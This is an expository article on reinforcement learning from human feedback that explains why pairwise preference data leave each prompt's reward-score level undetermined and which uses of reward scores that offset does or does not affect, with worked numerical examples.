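# What preference data leaves undetermined in language-model reward scores

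## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses come closer to what people prefer. People compare responses, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and a training procedure then shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages that developers run after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Developers use RLHF for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

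The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on tasks whose reward was hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the one they preferred. A neural network fitted to these picks then supplied the reward, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to train the new behaviours. The team asked for comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. The field has mostly kept to comparisons, but a comparison carries less information than a rating, and this causes much of the trouble with reward scores.

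By 2020 researchers were applying the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarization to the wide range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. Their labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

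### One choice between two summaries

A post from the summarization project illustrates the procedure. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They are going to cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. This post is the prompt, x. One candidate summary, y1, mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The other, y2, mentions that it is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited, and asks for tips. A model trained only to imitate written summaries produced y1, and a model already trained on human feedback produced y2.

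An annotator reads the post and the two summaries and picks the better one. In this project, the better summary was the one that more faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary. If the annotator picks y2, the dataset records the post, the winner and the loser. It doesn't record how much better y2 was or whether either summary was good.

Another annotator might have picked y1. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labelers and gave them detailed instructions, and those labelers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Any account of such choices therefore has to be probabilistic.

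Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking a labeler to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but all of those pairs come from the same prompt. In the robot experiments, the two clips generally began from different situations, because the team did not assume it could reset the simulator to a state of its choosing. With language models, the practice is to compare two responses to the same prompt, and nobody asks an annotator whether a summary of the beach post is better than a summary of another post.

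### From choices to scores

Converting choices into numerical scores relies on a model that statisticians developed for taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters judge more easily when they have few samples before them. In 1952 he and Milton Terry proposed giving each item a positive "worth" w and setting the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at w_i/(w_i + w_j). Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess players. Bradley and Terry's work dealt with disagreement between judges from the beginning. In one of their examples, which compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, the first taster chose the roast from diet one in one comparison out of ten, and the second taster chose it in seven out of ten.

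If one writes each worth as an exponential, w = exp(r), the formula takes the shape in which it appears in work on language models:

P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to response y to prompt x, and the logistic function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0 means even odds. With a gap of 1, people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Conversely, if 73 out of 100 annotators pick y2 over y1, the gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Scores are therefore measured in units of log odds, and the size of the unit depends on how consistently annotators choose.

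According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, developers commonly build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. Ouyang and colleagues started with a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and removed its final layer, which predicts the next word.

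Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset. Suppose that the untrained reward model gives both beach summaries the same score. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Once y2 stands one point above y1, the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator picked y1, the same scores would cost 1.31. The loss falls at the same rate whether one raises the winner's score or lowers the loser's, and this rate is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice: 0.27 at a gap of 1, and only 0.05 at a gap of 3. If the dataset held this one choice and nothing else, training would go on widening the gap, ever more slowly. Contrary choices halt it. When 73 in 100 annotators favour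 y2, the loss on that pair is lowest where the gap reproduces the 73%.

A reward model's within-prompt accuracy is how often it ranks two responses to the same prompt as people do. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

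### From scores to a policy

In reinforcement learning the system that acts is the policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. Training starts from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model π_ref, which developers have usually fine-tuned on good example answers. If the only aim were a high score, the policy could drift towards whatever text happens to receive one, including text unlike anything an annotator ever compared. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. The objective, for each prompt, is to choose the policy π that maximizes

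E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The KL coefficient β is the increase in average score needed to offset each one-unit increase in KL divergence.

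In a training step, the policy writes a summary of the beach post, the reward model scores the whole summary, and the program subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in these projects proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the summary more or less likely depending on the result. This stage doesn't use human labels directly. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, so the policy's progress depended on how well the reward model's scores generalized to new text.

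The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A small β makes this factor grow faster with the score, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The reweighted probabilities no longer add up to 1, and dividing by the partition function Z(x) makes them do so. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y to the prompt x.

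As an invented example, suppose the two beach summaries are the only possible responses, the reference model produces y1 with probability 0.6 and y2 with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores them 2.2 and 3.2. With β = 1 the weights are 0.6 × e^2.2 = 5.4 and 0.4 × e^3.2 = 9.8, so Z(x) is 15.2 and the optimal policy produces y2 about 64% of the time. That share is 83% with β = 0.5 and 42% with β = 10. The first policy is the best available for β = 1 because both responses have the same net reward (the score minus the penalty term), so shifting a little probability from one to the other gains nothing. The net reward is 3.2 − 0.48 = 2.72 for y2 and 2.2 + 0.52 = 2.72 for y1, whose penalty term is negative because y1 is rarer than it was under the reference model.

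Real prompts allow an enormous number of responses, so even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial and adjustment, without computing the sum.

### Two ways to shorten the procedure

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n responses to the prompt from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the two-summary example, the result is y1 only if all n draws are y1, so the chance of ending with y2 is 1 − 0.6^n: 40% for one draw, 64% for two, 87% for four. A larger n gives a higher score but moves further from the reference model, much as a smaller β does. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that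 the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which several earlier papers had wrongly given as the exact value. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the true figure in this example is 0.48.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in theory, DPO arrives at the same policy as the two-stage procedure. One can still derive an implicit reward from the trained policy.

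### A single score

In the example, the scores of 2.2 and 3.2 predict that 73% of people would prefer the second summary to the first. Scores of 0 and 1, or 102.2 and 103.2, would make the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues noted that their learning problem left the position of the rewards undetermined, so they normalized them to an average of zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations, because a shift doesn't change the loss. These conventions only set an average over many prompts, so a developer still can't interpret the second beach summary's score of 3.2 without a rival summary's score to compare it with.

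## Why comparisons cannot fix the level of scores for a prompt

A reward model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing its predictions. Adding 100 points to the score of every summary of the beach post and subtracting 40 from the score of every summary of another post would leave the training loss the same.

### A separate offset for every prompt

Let c be any function that assigns a number to each prompt, and define a second reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

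r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The Bradley-Terry model computes its probability only from this difference, so each recorded choice has the same probability under both rewards. The loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is also the same under both. The number c(x) is the prompt offset.

The function c can be large or irregular, and its average need not be zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the same subtraction leaves every pairwise accuracy and every within-prompt ranking unchanged, so a test on held-out comparisons cannot detect the offset either. Longer rankings don't reveal it. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, an annotator repeatedly picks the best of the remaining responses, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r). Rafailov and colleagues proved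 that the factor exp(c(x)) cancels at every step.

The converse also holds: if one knows the preference probability for every pair of responses to every prompt, the offset is the only thing left open. Suppose that r and r′ agree on all of these probabilities:

σ(r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2)) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) for all x, y1 and y2

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so it never takes the same value at two different gaps, and the gaps themselves must be equal. Rearranging gives

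r′(x, y1) − r(x, y1) = r′(x, y2) − r(x, y2)

The left side doesn't depend on y2 and the right side doesn't depend on y1, so the difference between r′ and r is the same number, c(x), for every response to x. Therefore r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The proof uses only the fact that σ is strictly increasing, so the same offset remains in the Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) considers both models. The proof does assume that the steepness of the curve is known. If the noise temperature were unknown, the scale of the scores would also be undetermined.

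Papers differ in how fully they state that preference data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and call this a "well-known under-specification issue". Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for the same reason. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the invariance and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, conclude that the average score a language model would earn on a given prompt is "not identified". *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) more loosely describes the reward as identifiable up to "an additive constant", which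 is true but could suggest a single constant for the whole model. A developer could remove a single constant with one subtraction, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, each with its own undetermined constant.

### Linked and unlinked comparisons

The converse assumed a known preference probability for every pair of responses, but real datasets cover very few pairs. Suppose the reward is a table with an independent score for each response to each prompt. If annotators compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, their choices determine the score gaps for those two pairs. The sum of these gaps is the gap between y1 and y3, although nobody compared them. If no chain of comparisons joins two responses, adding the same amount to the scores of the first response and everything linked to it leaves every compared gap unchanged. *Uncertainty-Normalized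 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that two tables with the same compared gaps differ by a constant on each group of linked responses. The comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined per group, and a prompt can have several groups.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach a matching result by analyzing the loss in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the actual split of choices and the predicted one. Each pair's weight is how often annotators compared it, so a pair that nobody compared doesn't affect the loss. The best fit is therefore guaranteed to recover the preference probabilities only for the pairs in the data.

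Take an invented prompt with four responses, A, B, C and D. Annotators compare A with B, and 73% choose A, which makes the gap 1. They compare C with D, and 88% choose C, which makes the gap 2. Nobody compares a response from the first pair with one from the second. Every row below fits these choices equally well:

| A | B | C | D | Order, best first | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
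| 1 | 0 | −3 | −5 | A, B, C, D | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | A, C, B, D | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | C, A, B, D | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | C, A, D, B | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | C, D, A, B | 0.2% |

Six orders put A above B and C above D. The data exclude only the order A, C, D, B, because the gap of 2 between C and D doesn't fit inside the gap of 1 between A and B. Best-of-n sampling over the four responses would return A with the first two tables and C with the other three. The missing information therefore affects the ranking within the prompt, but adding the same offset to all of the prompt's scores never does.

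Comparing B with C resolves this. If annotators split evenly, then C scores 0 and D scores −2, A is the best response, and 73% should prefer it to C. The only change that would still leave every prediction the same is adding one constant to all four scores. Comparing A with D would determine nothing further, because the scores already predict that 95% will choose A. If only 70% did, no set of scores would reproduce all four splits, and the fitted scores would be a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that break the Bradley-Terry assumption in this way. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the assumption held.

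### One pair per prompt

Sun and colleagues observe that each response in a language-model preference dataset is typically compared with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. They contrast this with the public arena where people vote between chatbots. There, the same statistical model is used to estimate 130 scores from more than 1.7 million votes, and the average chatbot appears in over 26,000 of them.

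Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that 10,160 of the 10,161 training prompts in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, have exactly two responses. From these ratings they formed 6,667 preference pairs, leaving out ties. A table that gives each response in those pairs its own independent score has 13,334 entries. The comparisons constrain only the 6,667 score differences within pairs, which leaves 6,667 numbers undetermined, one level for each prompt. Ranking more responses per prompt reduces the undetermined share but never eliminates it. Ranking four responses constrains three numbers out of four, and ranking nine constrains eight out of nine.

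### When one response always wins

Even the gap between two responses' scores has no finite best-fitting value if every recorded choice between them goes the same way. When one annotator judges a pair once, the winner's share is 100%, so the odds and the gap that fits them are infinite. The loss on that pair is 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows without ever reaching zero, so no finite scores minimize it.

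*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the condition under which a free table has a best fit that is unique up to a constant. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, which means that one can get from any response to any other by following arrows. Otherwise, the responses can be divided into an upper and a lower group such that no lower response ever beat an upper one. Raising all the upper scores by the same amount then never makes a recorded choice less probable. As the upper scores rise, the loss keeps falling if annotators ever compared responses across the two groups, and stays flat if they didn't, as in the example with four responses.

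Suppose that A and B each win some of their comparisons with each other, and both always beat C. The fitted gap between A and B is then finite, but C's score goes to minus infinity. If a single labeler ranks four responses and nobody else judges them, every comparison agrees with the ranking, so all three gaps between neighbors are infinite. Theoretical guarantees tend to rule out infinite gaps by assumption. For example, the error bounds of Pukdee and colleagues require every candidate reward function to stay below a fixed limit. In practice, gaps also stay finite because training stops at some point, so the size of a gap that rests on one choice partly reflects how long training ran.

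### What a shared network fills in

A reward model is a network that uses the same parameters for all prompts. Sun and colleagues describe this as regression, in which the model predicts a score from features of the text. Sharing parameters helps with infinite gaps. If annotators favour the more complete summary in 73% of many similar pairs, the network can learn a gap of about 1 for such pairs, even though each pair has only one judgment. The network also scores responses that no chain of comparisons links, based on the assumption that similar texts deserve similar scores.

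This pooling does not remove the offset. In the simplest such model, the score is a weighted sum of features, so the gap between two responses is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. The length of the post is the same for both summaries, so its weight has no effect on the loss, and the comparisons do not move it from its starting value. A deep network mixes features of the prompt with features of the response, so its levels do shift while it learns the gaps, but the comparisons do not determine where they end up. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that any regularity in the levels would come from the pretrained language model from which the reward model was built.

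Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset connects the responses that matter at test time, for any family of reward functions. The more two functions in the family can differ on the test responses while nearly agreeing on the score gaps between compared responses, the lower the dataset's connectivity. If the family lets each response have any score, independent of the others, connectivity is zero exactly when the comparisons split the responses into groups with no comparisons between them. The measure uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it.

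They then trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four layers on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity and reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback had the second-highest connectivity and the highest accuracy, 82.2%, which the team attributes to its larger gaps. Connectivity is at best a rough guide to accuracy, because four datasets are a small sample and PKU-SafeRLHF narrowly beat HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity.

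### The question put to annotators

More comparisons can link responses within a prompt and make infinite score gaps finite, but no number of them can determine the prompt's offset, because annotators only choose the better of two responses to one prompt. If people split 73 to 27 over two excellent summaries of the beach post and also over two useless ones, both pairs produce the same data. Hiring more labelers, training them better or fitting a larger network doesn't distinguish the two cases.

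Asking annotators other questions would help fix the level. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually accurate, are not underdetermined, because shifting their scores would worsen the fit. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula also applies to responses to different prompts. If annotators compared a summary of the beach post with a summary of another post, their choices would determine the difference between the two posts' score levels.

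## Which uses of reward scores are unaffected by the offset

Some decisions don't depend on the prompt offsets, and a developer who makes only such decisions can leave the offsets undetermined. A use of reward scores is safe if adding an arbitrary number c(x) to all of prompt x's scores, with a different number for each prompt, can never change the decision. If some choice of c changes it, the decision depends on something that within-prompt comparisons don't determine.

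Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general version of this test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data as the output of a function f of the true reward, and the intended use as the output of another function g. The data suffice for the use if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. If the data are complete preference probabilities, two rewards have the same f exactly when they differ by some c(x). They also prove that a change to the reward that doesn't affect a quantity doesn't affect anything computed from that quantity. A program therefore passes the test if it first subtracts one response's score from another's for the same prompt and then uses only these differences, however complicated its later steps are.

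Even when the offset doesn't affect a use of reward scores, the gaps between scores may be wrong. If no chain of comparisons links two responses, the preference data doesn't determine even their order.

### Two reward models that no comparison can tell apart

Two reward models score the same two responses to each of two prompts. The first model gives the responses to prompt 1 scores of 2 and 1, and the responses to prompt 2 scores of 0.5 and −1. The second model gives the same scores on prompt 1 but adds 4 to both scores on prompt 2, making them 4.5 and 3. Both models predict that 73% of people prefer the first response to prompt 1 and 82% prefer the first response to prompt 2.

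A developer who wants the better response to each prompt gets the same two responses from either model. If the developer instead wants the best two of all four responses, the first model gives both responses to prompt 1 and the second gives both responses to prompt 2. An offset between 0.5 and 3 would have given one response to each prompt. The offset controls how many responses to each prompt are selected, but the weaker response to a prompt is never selected ahead of the stronger one.

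### Decisions within one prompt

Ranking the responses to a prompt and measuring pairwise accuracy both pass, since they use only the signs of score differences.

Developers also use scores to label new preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues took the openings of 25,000 film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, and used a sentiment classifier's scores to label all six pairs of continuations. Adding the same number to all four scores would not have changed the labels. If a developer also discarded pairs whose score gap was below some minimum, the offset wouldn't affect which pairs remained.

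The offset doesn't affect best-of-n because it adds the same amount to all n scores, so the highest score stays the highest. It does affect a program that draws responses one at a time and stops at the first score above 1. With the first model, this program would reject both responses to prompt 2, and with the second it would accept whichever came first.

The offset also need not affect the choice of which language model answers a prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the mean score of each of five language models on a prompt, then pick the model with the highest prediction, minus a penalty for computing cost if cost matters. They judge the choice by its regret, which is the best model's mean score on that prompt minus the chosen model's. The offset is the same for all five means, so it changes neither the best choice nor the regret. Their predictors are linear ridge regressions on a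 numerical representation of the prompt. If all five are trained on the same prompts with the same settings, an offset adds the same amount to each prediction, even if the regression fits the offset badly, so the choice stays the same.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also mention an alternative, the cascade, which queries models in turn until a scoring model rates an answer acceptable. If acceptable means scoring above a fixed number, changing the offset changes how often the cascade goes on to the next model.

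### The KL-regularized optimum

Reinforcement learning uses scores from thousands of prompts, so one might expect the offset to matter there. In theory it doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues prove this from the formula for the optimal policy. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), the new partition function is

Z′(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) = exp(c(x)/β) Z(x)

because c(x) is the same in every term of the sum. The numerator gains the same factor, and the two cancel:

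π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) / Z′(x) = exp(c(x)/β) π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / (exp(c(x)/β) Z(x)) = π*(y|x)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response to prompt 2, and β = 1. With scores of 0.5 and −1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18 and Z is 1.008, so the optimal policy gives the first response 82% of the time. With scores of 4.5 and 3, the weights are 45.0 and 10.0, Z is 55.1, and the share is still 82%. Adding 4 to both scores multiplied both weights and Z by e^4, or about 54.6.

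The offset does change the value of the objective. For a policy q on a single prompt, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the average score minus the KL penalty as

β log Z(x) − β KL(q(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

Adding c(x) to the scores raises the first term by c(x) and leaves the second unchanged. Every policy's objective rises by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. In the example, the best policy's value rises from 0.008 to 4.008. A policy's value can therefore be used to judge its quality only when compared with another policy's value on the same prompt.

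A real language model has a limited number of parameters and can't match π* on every prompt. The offset still doesn't change which of the policies the network can represent is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's objective, namely the average of c(x) over the training prompts. This holds only if the policy has no influence over which prompts it receives. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the later prompts. If a developer scored every turn and trained on the total, an offset would reward the model for steering conversations towards prompts with high offsets. Even with single-turn prompts, offsets can still affect a finite training run, because the result only concerns the optimum.

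### Averages over many prompts

Suppose policy A always writes the first response in the example and policy B always writes the second. The first reward model gives them mean scores of 1.25 and 0, and the second gives them 3.25 and 2. Policy A leads by 1.25 in both cases, because each prompt's offset enters both means once and cancels in the difference. The share of prompts on which A outscores B is also unaffected.

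Theory about best-of-n uses the same kind of difference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and the KL-regularized policy by the gap between their mean scores, divided by β. The bound holds when the regularized policy is at least as far from the reference model as best-of-n is. The offset cancels in the gap because both means are taken over the same prompts.

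The offset changes a mean score reported on its own. Policy A's mean is 1.25 under the first model and 3.25 under the second, though both models imply the same preferences. The offset also changes percentage improvements, because they depend on where zero is. A's mean is 62.5% above B's under the second model, but the percentage is undefined under the first, where B's mean is 0.

When two policies are scored on different prompts, the offset can change which one scores higher. Suppose A answers only prompt 1 and B answers only prompt 2. With the first reward model, A scores 2 and B scores −1, so A leads by 3. With the second, A still scores 2 but B scores 3, so B leads by 1. In general, the offset changes A's lead by the average of c(x) over A's prompts minus its average over B's. These averages cancel when the prompts are the same, and approximately cancel when each policy receives a large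 random sample from the same source. They may not cancel when a developer compares a published mean score with a mean from a different test set.

Statistics computed over scores pooled across prompts also depend on the per-prompt offset c. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the share of score variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, depending on the choice of c. The correlation between scores and human ratings across many prompts changes with c, even though the ranking of responses within each prompt stays the same.

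### Fixed cut-offs

A cut-off compares one score with a constant, so the offset does not cancel. With a cut-off of 1.5, only the better response to prompt 1 passes under the first model in the example. Under the second model, both responses to prompt 2 also pass, including the one that 82% of people would rank below the other. Developers use such cut-offs to filter training data or block unsafe outputs.

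Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a rated dataset. For five of the six reward models, the same cut-offs kept between 46% and 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may contain better responses, so the increase can't be attributed to the offset alone, but it shows that a cut-off chosen on one set of prompts may not keep a similar share on another.

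*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, for both safety gating and routing between models. Routing needs calibration when it uses a cascade with a cut-off, but not when it chooses the highest-scoring model for each prompt. A calibration layer whose only input is the score does not remove the problem, because it assigns the same probability to a score of 3 on every prompt, although a 3 can mean a good response to one prompt and a poor response to another. Calibration works only to the extent that the reward model's scores already reflect quality across prompts, or that the layer also receives information about the prompt.

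### Increasing transformations

Another way to change the scores is to pass them all through one increasing function, such as doubling or the exponential, which keeps the order of the whole pool but can alter the gaps. The table shows the effect of each change, where "can change" means that some offset or some increasing function alters the result.

| Use of the scores | Adding c(x) to each prompt's scores | Applying one increasing function to all scores |
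|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect |
| Pairwise accuracy | No effect | No effect |
| Labelling the better response in a pair | No effect | No effect |
| Predicted share of people preferring one response | No effect | Can change |
| KL-regularized optimum | No effect | Can change |
| Choosing a language model for each prompt by mean score | No effect | Can change |
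| Difference in mean score between policies on the same prompts | No effect | Can change |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool from many prompts | Can change | No effect |
| Accepting scores above a fixed cut-off | Can change | Can change |
| Mean score quoted alone | Can change | Can change |
| Comparing mean scores on different prompts | Can change | Can change |

Best-of-n would pick the same response even if a different increasing function were applied to each prompt's scores, because it uses only the order of the n scores. Selecting from a pool also uses the order across prompts, so the selection is guaranteed to stay the same only if one increasing function is applied to the scores for all prompts. A cut-off would keep the same responses if the developer applied the same function to it as to the scores.

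Means depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so applying an increasing function to the scores can change which of two language models has the higher mean, even on one prompt. Suppose one model always gets a score of 1, and another gets 2 half the time and −0.5 otherwise. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.75. Exponentiating the scores changes the means to 2.7 and 4.0, so the second model's mean is higher.

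The KL-regularized optimum depends on the gaps between scores on the same prompt. Taking exponentials of the first reward model's scores changes the gap on prompt 1 from 1 to 4.67, and on prompt 2 from 1.5 to 1.28. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response and β = 1, the optimal policy's probability of giving the better response rises from 73% to 99% on prompt 1 and falls from 82% to 78% on prompt 2. Doubling the scores could be undone by doubling β, since *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number preserves the optimum. No single β can undo the exponential, because it widened one gap and narrowed the other.

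The difference fades as the KL penalty weakens. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, for a family of reward transformations, that the KL divergence between the optimal policies under any two of them shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that the scores of the reference model's responses approximately follow a continuous distribution. When β is small enough, each optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and an increasing function doesn't change which responses score highest. In the example, at β = 0.1, the better response to each prompt gets more than 99.99% of the probability with either the original scores or their exponentials.

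## How the offset affects reinforcement learning in practice

Offsets don't change the optimal policy. However, training only moves towards that policy in many small steps, each based on a few sampled responses, and an offset changes those steps.

### Noise in the policy gradient

The simplest algorithms follow the policy gradient. For each sampled response, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by a small multiple of

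r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of y fastest. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. Averaged over responses sampled from the policy, these steps raise the expected score. The examples below omit the KL penalty because it only adjusts the score in the formula.

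An offset adds c(x) ∇ log π(y|x) to every step. The average of this extra term is zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) c(x) ∇ log π(y|x) = c(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = c(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = 0

The last equality holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The offset therefore doesn't bias the gradient, but each sample still contains the extra term, so the estimates vary more.

For prompt 2 in the earlier example, one reward model gives the two responses 0.5 and −1, and the other gives them 4.5 and 3. If the policy has a single parameter, the log odds of writing the first response, and currently writes each response half the time, then ∇ log π is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second.

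| Scores | Step if the policy writes the first response | Step if it writes the second | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| Either pair, minus its mean | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The offset of 4 makes the standard deviation of the gradient estimate 15 times larger, so a developer would need 225 times as many samples for the same precision. Whenever the policy writes the worse response, the update also makes that response more likely, because the scores are 4.5 and 3 and both are positive.

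Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that large offsets keep a policy close to familiar text and small ones push it towards unfamiliar text. Their argument is theoretical and they do not test the effect in isolation, but the gradient provides a possible explanation. When all scores are positive, training makes the responses the policy samples more likely and the others less likely, and when all scores are negative it does the opposite.

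The standard remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the score. A baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled response, and it leaves the average step unchanged for the same reason that the offset does. If adding c(x) to the scores also raises the baseline by c(x), the offset cancels in every sample. The difference between the score and the baseline is called the advantage.

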